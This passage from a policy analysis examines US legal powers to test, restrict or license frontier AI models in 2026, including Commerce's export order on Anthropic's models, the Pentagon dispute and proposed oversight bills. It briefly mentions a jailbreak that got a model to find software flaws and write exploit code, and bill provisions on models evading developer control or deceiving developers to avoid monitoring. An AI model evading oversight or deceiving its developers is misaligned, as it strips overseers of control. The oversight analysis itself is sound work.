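- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ calculations per second, in one data centre with very fast internal connections.

A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one. Counting calculations is convenient because a company knows the number before it finishes training. But the count is a crude measure of danger because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The lower biological threshold could at least have covered some of the specialised design tools.

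Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The rescission ended the reporting duty but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a president could restore the duty with a new order while the act's powers last.

It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act's powers are still in force. Most were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Congress had already postponed the date once that winter, from 30 January, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It may have done so again in September, when it extended the 2015 information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that money was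 still going out under the act in late October. That makes a complete lapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the government can often keep spending money it committed earlier.

During a previous lapse, in autumn 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not award new priority contracts but could still carry out existing ones. The power to demand information might last longer. Section 705 gives the president this power for two years after the act is no longer in effect, but Congress also included section 705 among the provisions that expire. A company that received a demand during a lapse could reasonably ask a court to decide which rule applies.

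No company appears to have gone to court over the reporting duty Biden imposed. A challenger's obvious argument would have been that a chatbot's score on a biology test has nothing to do with defence production. The government could have answered that it needs to know how reliable and secure its suppliers' products are. That answer has become stronger as defence agencies have started using the models, but it is weaker for developers with no defence customers.

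The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power that does not expire. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can order companies to file special reports. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and their large investors about their partnerships. It could also ask about safety tests, but it mainly works on competition and consumer protection and has few people who could judge an answer about pathogens.

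If investigators show a judge probable cause, they can get a warrant to see what a particular user asked a chatbot. This helps once they have a suspect, but it does not let them search every customer's conversations to find one.

### Testing a model

No statute clearly lets a federal agency demand an unreleased model and test it. The government could try to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act by arguing that testing a model is a way of inspecting property. But Congress wrote that section for factories and account books, and a company would probably object that experimenting on its product goes well beyond inspecting it.

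Title I of the same act lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company generally has to accept such an order only for things it normally supplies. A federal tester could probably use this power to get priority access to a commercial model, but testers also need a version without safeguards, which a company does not normally sell.

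The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, though for a different purpose. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the act to make the company supply Claude without those restrictions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to compel a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act allowed it.

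Contracts are a simpler option. The government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer lets it test the model first. But this has little effect on a company that sells nothing to the government, or one that gives its model away.

### Delaying or stopping a release

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority to make companies get permission before releasing an AI model, but it doesn't ban licensing altogether. The Federal Register text provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. "This section" is section 3, which sets up the classified cyber tests and the voluntary access to models before release.

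Agencies can still rely on other laws, because section 5(a) of the order preserves the authority they already have by statute. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models under export law. Congress could also pass a licensing law, and Trump could amend the order. Section 5(c) says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not sue merely because an agency had ignored section 3(c).

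However, no other law seems to give the government a general power to block a release inside the United States. Title I of the Defense Production Act is mainly for requiring companies to supply goods and services. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as lying about safeguards, but it would have to prove its case, and an honest company with a dangerous model might not have deceived anyone.

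The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 comes closest to a general power to stop people from sharing dangerous information, though it covers only nuclear secrets. It makes it a crime to communicate secret information about nuclear weapons with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help a foreign country. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the act. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article, based on public sources and interviews, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar material, and no appeals court ruled on the injunction.

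A case against an AI developer would be harder than the one against *The Progressive* in at least one way, because the magazine had a finished article that a judge could read. A model's weights are numbers, and a court would have to decide whether publishing them communicates a secret that the model produces only when someone asks the right questions. The National Nuclear Security Administration's classified tests could supply the evidence, but the developer's lawyers would need clearances to dispute it.

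There is no equivalent for biology. The government can classify research that it owns or controls, but a private scientist's discovery about a virus isn't automatically secret. The same is true of chemical discoveries and most software flaws.

### What Commerce ordered in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. The same day, it released Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cyber work. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

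The letter imposed a licence requirement, though accounts often describe it as a ban. In the passage that News Times (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide", or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the requirement also applied to some of Anthropic's own employees, though not to US citizens or permanent residents. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened prosecution. A deliberate violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison.

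Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The restrictions then ended in stages.

- 12 June: the licence requirement takes effect until further notice.
- 26 June: Lutnick exempts Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The restrictions on Fable 5 stay in place.
- 30 June: Lutnick lifts the requirement for both models, after 18 days.
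- 1 July: Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the item. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce regularly sends such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

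### Why Commerce acted

The letter gave no facts to support its finding of risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the licence requirement did very little to keep these capabilities from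 attackers.

Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concerns to reviewers at the NSA as well as Amazon executives. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

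These accounts overlap. Both sides trace the episode to Amazon's findings, and although Kessler denies that a phone call was the basis, a call could still have prompted an evaluation. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the findings were and how well Anthropic handled them. The public evidence about the danger favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Ma (2026) that it was not aimed at offensive use. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and Transformer has reported that CAISI's earlier tests had little effect on the decision. The government has published no evaluation of its own. The public evidence is too limited to judge how Anthropic responded before 12 June.

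Officials could still defend acting before they were sure. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. A narrow bypass might have been the first sign of a broader one, and Fable 5 was available to millions of users. But these reasons support a pause of a few days to investigate more than they support either an 18-day pause or a restriction on Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards to get around.

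The explanations for ending the restrictions were vague too. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In the 26 June letter, he cited progress on safeguards and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with federal testers, and computing power for government research. Officials have no clear legal power to demand any of these.

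### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal problems in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is that it is unclear what Commerce was controlling. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule had covered the weights of certain models, which are easier to think of as technology, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

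Using a model from abroad may also not count as an export. When a user in France asks Fable 5 a question, the user receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that remote use of software is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce lacks that power now.

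The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that applies to every foreigner in every country. Commerce might have an easier argument for a model that gave serious help with CBRN weapons, because export rules already restrict items that someone may use to make such weapons, whoever the buyer is. The objection about remote access would remain.

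Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction removed. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for the kind of letter that imposed the restriction.

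Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The company argued in its complaint that the order went beyond what the export statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court little to decide, and no court appears to have ruled on the order.

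Even if the order was lawful, it could not prohibit a domestic release, because a developer that could verify its customers' status could have kept serving Americans. Export rules also exclude most software and information that anyone can freely obtain, so a company that published its weights openly might not be covered at all. Commerce could try to rewrite that exclusion, but the new rule would face a much stronger free-speech challenge.

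The case has nevertheless changed how companies behave. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. On 26 June, the government got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 by asking, without needing to issue an order. OpenAI released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

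### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions. If a foreign intelligence service were buying access to an American AI model through front companies, the Treasury could use the act to freeze the companies' assets and prohibit anyone in the United States from dealing with them.

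Commerce also uses the act to ban technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It could probably do the same to a paid chatbot service run from China. Free downloads of AI models would be harder to ban, because the act exempts "informational materials" in any format. Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are also informational materials.

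Biden's 2023 order told Commerce to use these powers to make cloud computing companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalized it. Neither the rule nor the act would apply to an American company that releases an American model to American users.

The Defense Production Act's allocation power might go further. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to stop exporters from shipping masks and gloves abroad without approval. In theory, a president could use the same power to reserve a model for hospitals and power companies. But to control the civilian market, the president would have to find that the product is scarce and essential to defence. A company can copy a model as often as it likes, so scarcity would be easier to show for the chips that run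 it.

### Government contracts as leverage

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining restrictions. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

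On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. The designation also broke the procurement statute that Hegseth had invoked. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures had been taken. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

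Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, so an agency could still buy only from developers that submit their models for biological and cyber testing, provided it applied the condition evenly. But under the ruling, it could not punish a company in the rest of its business, as the Pentagon did in this case.

The ruling may not settle the dispute, because Anthropic has a separate case in the federal appeals court in Washington over a designation under a different rule. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in late August. The appeals court had earlier declined to suspend that designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having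 judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

### Punishing misuse

Here the government's powers are clearest, because most of the relevant crimes do not depend on the tools a person used.

- Biological weapons: it is a crime to develop, make, acquire or possess a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life.
- Chemical weapons: a similar ban applies, and a court can impose the death penalty if someone dies.
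- Radiological and nuclear weapons: separate laws cover devices that spread radioactive material and the unlawful possession or use of nuclear material.
- Instructions: it is a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it in a violent crime, or knowing that the student plans to.
- Computer intrusion: the main statute covers unauthorised access and deliberate damage.

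These laws generally cover attempts and conspiracies, so the police can act before an attack. But an attempt normally requires intent and a substantial step toward the crime. Asking a chatbot about a toxin would rarely be enough by itself. If the same person then ordered the ingredients and rented a workshop, the conversation could be strong evidence of intent.

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit another crime during a break-in. It names the laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. An executive order can't create a crime or lengthen a sentence, so its effect depends on how many prosecutors and investigators the Justice Department assigns. Section 4 does not extend the same priority to cases where someone uses AI to plan a chemical or biological attack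 without breaking into a computer, although prosecutors can still bring those cases.

Criminal law does little to constrain AI developers. A developer that released a model with weak safeguards, hoping that nobody would misuse it, would usually lack the intent or specific knowledge that the relevant crimes require. Criminal law also has little effect on hackers in countries that won't extradite them, or on attackers who expect to die.

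### How the courts might respond

Judges have become less willing to find large new powers in old statutes. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In February 2026 it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. A general licensing system for AI models based on the Defense Production Act of 1950 or an export regulation would clearly be open to challenge on the same grounds.

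A narrower order aimed at a specific danger would be more likely to survive in court. Courts usually defer more to the executive on national security. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export statute from the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so an opponent would have to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority or had violated the Constitution, which is considerably harder than showing that it had decided carelessly.

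The free-speech objection depends on what the government restricts. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other, but they have also allowed the government to regulate what code does when it runs. The case for treating model weights as speech is weaker than for ordinary code, since even their developers can't read them, though researchers do publish weights to share their work. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are protected. An order against publishing them would be a prior restraint, which courts accept only in extreme cases. A limit on a paid service looks more like ordinary product regulation. Lin's ruling does not settle these questions, because it concerned punishment for the company's opinions.

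Her reasoning on fair procedure is more useful. She found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the government damaged its business, and that officials had not shown an urgent need to skip this step. The June export order has a similar weakness. Anthropic received no written explanation of the danger, and Lutnick published no standard for getting the restriction lifted. The government would have a better claim to urgency there, since the model was already in public use. Courts have also traditionally recognised no right to export. A judge might accept an immediate restriction if a prompt hearing followed, perhaps in secret, but be much less willing to accept one that lasted for months. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if Congress enacts it with a transparent and fair process.

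### Which aims have a legal basis

| Aim | Most plausible authority | Is the legal basis clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain safety-test results | Defense Production Act, section 705; Federal Trade Commission reports | Partly: the first may have lapsed, and the second serves other purposes |
| Obtain a suspect's chatbot records | Warrant | Yes |
| Test an unreleased model without the developer's consent | Defense Production Act, on a broad reading | No |
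| Require tests of models the government buys | Contract terms | Yes |
| Halt or delay a release inside the United States | None | No |
| Halt a release that would reveal nuclear weapon secrets | Atomic Energy Act injunction | Possibly, but untested for AI |
| Stop the publication of open weights on biological or cyber grounds | None | No |
| Keep foreigners from using an American model | Export controls | Disputed when the model stays on American servers |
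| Ban a foreign company's paid AI service | Emergency economic powers | Probably |
| Reserve a model for hospitals and utilities | Defense Production Act allocation power | No, unless the model is scarce |
| Punish a person who uses AI in an attack | Criminal statutes | Yes |
| Punish a developer for a careless release | Criminal statutes | No, without intent or knowledge |

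## Voluntary commitments, outside audits and mandatory review

Existing law gives federal officials no clear way to test an unreleased model without its developer's consent, or to stop a release inside the United States. There are three main proposals for filling that gap. Companies can promise to control and audit themselves, as six of them did in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Congress could require them to hire licensed outside verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would. Or the government could review models itself before release, as it would under the American AI Security Act. Only the Accord, which is not a law, is in effect so far.

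### The Accord and its dates

The Accord fits on one page. In the wording reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
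2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The list does not mention nuclear or radiological threats, though the phrase "areas like" could include them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured different things. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

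On 3 December 2026 the companies and the federal AI task force agreed on dates, according to CNA.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditor may therefore start work a month before any minimum standards exist. All the dates are for setting up the system, and no date is set for finishing an audit. The published wording also doesn't require a company to show the results to the government or the public.

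Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored its promises, but the case would be hard to win because a promise of "robust" controls is vague. The Accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies meet their deadlines, the basic structure will exist four months after they signed, whereas the main duties in the FRONTIER Act would begin a year or more after it became law.

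### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is also the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The bill sorts developers into tiers by their size over the previous three years, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

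| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue | AI development spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an annual auditor; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

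Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would affect only a handful of companies. It would cover only models trained on broad data for general use, which leaves out specialised biological design tools, however dangerous. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but could not lower them as training becomes more efficient.

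### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
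- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to the strict meaning of uplift, but companies could argue that it covers a plan a chatbot assembles from scattered public sources. A verifier would have to decide whether the assembled plan was "substantially similar" to its parts.

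A developer must reduce the risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model brings $50 billion in benefits and might enable an attack that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a 0.1% chance of the attack is an expected loss of $10 billion and the model passes, while a 1% chance is an expected loss of $100 billion and it fails. Current evidence on biological attacks isn't precise enough to distinguish between those probabilities, so different verifiers could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. The standard would also allow a more profitable or useful model to carry more risk to people who have no say in its release.

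### How verifiers would get and lose their licences

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe and check repairs and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

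A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, it failed to follow the plan, it was no longer independent or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report the problems they find.

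The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask the verifier to soften it before the government saw it. The developer would have to publish the report within 30 days, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and national security.

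Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, argues that a competitive market would keep up with the science better than fixed rules, and that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill gives less support to the claim about accountability, because a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty for poor work would therefore be losing the licence, perhaps after the disaster. But without the immunity, the job might attract few organisations, since one biological attack could cost far more than any insurer would cover.

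### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Critical incidents would include stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as "loss of control", which the bill does not define, but the visa applications might not. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

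The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it on new findings. The company could challenge a final order in federal court, but could bring only constitutional claims before one was issued.

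These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would have to state its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it, which Commerce's June 2026 export order against Anthropic did not do. Officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as foreign espionage.

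### Government review under the American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, Commerce would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

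The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk does not list nuclear weapons. Leaving them out of the review would be strange, because testing models for nuclear risks depends most on government secrets. The NSA would have 30 days to finish the review and could get another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government did not finish the review on time, the developer could deploy the model.

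Releasing a model by default when the review deadline passes protects companies from officials who delay a decision indefinitely. But it also means that if the NSA had too few testers to finish a review in time, the model would be released as if it had passed. The models that take longest to test would be the most likely to be released this way. A safer version might let the NSA ask a court for more time if it had already found a specific danger.

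### Testing by the Energy Department and a permanent CAISI

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part, though the model would not have to pass the tests. Developers that broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day.

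There is a good case for using the Energy Department because it has supercomputers, secure laboratories and staff who already test models for nuclear risks. Its national laboratories also employ biologists and chemists. The NSA is stronger in cyber operations, so a review covering all five threat areas would need people from both agencies.

Another bill would make CAISI permanent but would not require companies to submit models to it. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double CAISI's current funding. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The $20 million is about a quarter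 of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, and $100 million would be somewhat more than that budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

### One model under each design

Suppose each design is fully in force, and a very large American developer plans to release a fictional model, Juniper, on 1 June. In April, the company's own tests show that Juniper gives expert help with dangerous pathogens and that its filters miss some of the requests they should block.

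Under the Accord, the internal team sees the test results first. The outside auditor checks whether the company's controls work but does not have to test Juniper itself, and the board committee receives the reports. Federal officials see nothing unless the company also takes part in voluntary pre-release model testing. Only the company can delay Juniper. If it dismisses the auditor or leaves the Accord, it faces bad publicity but no fine.

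Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier learns of the results through its access to the developer. On 1 May it decides that its earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, and it has until 8 May to tell Commerce and the developer. The developer must describe its planned repairs by 15 May, the verifier must give an opinion on them by 22 May, and Commerce must have both by 29 May. Even if the opinion is damning, the developer can release Juniper on 1 June unless the Secretary intervenes. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order on 30 May could delay the release until 14 July, and a final order could delay it until mid-October or, with renewals, longer.

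A developer that refused the verifier access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The maximum is about a fifth of average daily revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, but it would matter much less to a company as large as Google. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could get up to ten years in prison.

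Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives Juniper to the NSA by 2 May. After the first 30 days, the NSA extends its review to 1 July and recommends a better filter. The developer delays the release until that filter is ready. If the NSA has not finished by 1 July, the developer can release Juniper with the old filter. A developer that refuses to submit the model cannot lawfully release it, though MeriTalk mentions no specific penalty.

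| Design | Who outside the company sees the model or its test results | Who can delay release | Maximum delay | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Auditor that the company chooses | The company | None imposed | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier; Commerce receives reports | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | 45 days, then 90-day orders that can be renewed | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million for defying an order |
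| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA | 60 days, plus time to carry out recommendations | No lawful release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Energy Department, if the developer does not take part | No fixed period | No lawful release; at least $1 million a day |
| CAISI bill | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The company | None imposed | No penalty |

The table leaves out what happens before release. Juniper may spend months inside the company writing code and running experiments, and a thief could steal the model during that time. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would require large developers to summarise its risks for Commerce about every three months. The NSA review starts only when the company wants to deploy the model, so it might come too late to prevent an accident during testing, like the Hugging Face attack.

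### Delay and competition with China

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who favours safety rules, says the argument he hears against them is competition with China (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The argument is that a review might delay American products while Chinese developers release theirs freely. Customers could then switch to Chinese models with weaker safeguards, which would leave the United States poorer and less safe.

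The size of this effect depends on how the review is designed. The FRONTIER Act would cause no routine delay. A fixed 30-day review would move every American release back by a month, but the delays would not add up from model to model, because a company could start on the next one while the NSA tested the last. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber capability, so a month's delay would use up a noticeable part of the lead. Frequent updates are a bigger problem, because a company might always have a version waiting for approval if Commerce's rules treated every monthly improvement as a substantial modification.

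An American review cannot cover Chinese open-weight models before their release. A separate Gottheimer bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would keep these models off government devices. This would protect federal agencies from hidden flaws in the models but would not stop an attacker from using one.

### Independence, secrets and staff

Companies know more about their models than anyone else, so they have a strong claim to help write the standards. But the industry could shape the rules to suit itself or to keep out competitors, which is known as regulatory capture. Nolan reported in August that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the government was keeping its voluntary framework private. The six signatories of the Accord will also write the standards that their auditors apply.

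The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by giving small developers fewer duties and requiring verifiers to disclose their funding. But the developer would still choose its verifier and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Congress could reduce verifiers' incentive to go easy on developers by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

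NSA reviewers would not depend on the developer for their income, but they work for the president. After the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic, a company could reasonably worry that its politics would affect its review. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would help, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure partly shows.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. He is clearly right about nuclear weapons, but his argument is weaker for biology and hacking, where researchers do much of the testing with unclassified material. The government could also give some verifiers clearances. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for that, but it would let verifiers subcontract specialised work.

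Supporters of private verification can point to the government's shortage of experts. CAISI is small, and the NSA is not known for expertise in biology. If six companies each submitted five new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have two or three reviews under way at any time, or about five if it used every extension. Private verifiers could probably hire faster and pay more. Outside verification therefore reduces the number of experts the government needs, but the government would still need some very good ones to judge the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives its new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules and authorises no money for the work.

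### One national rule or several state laws

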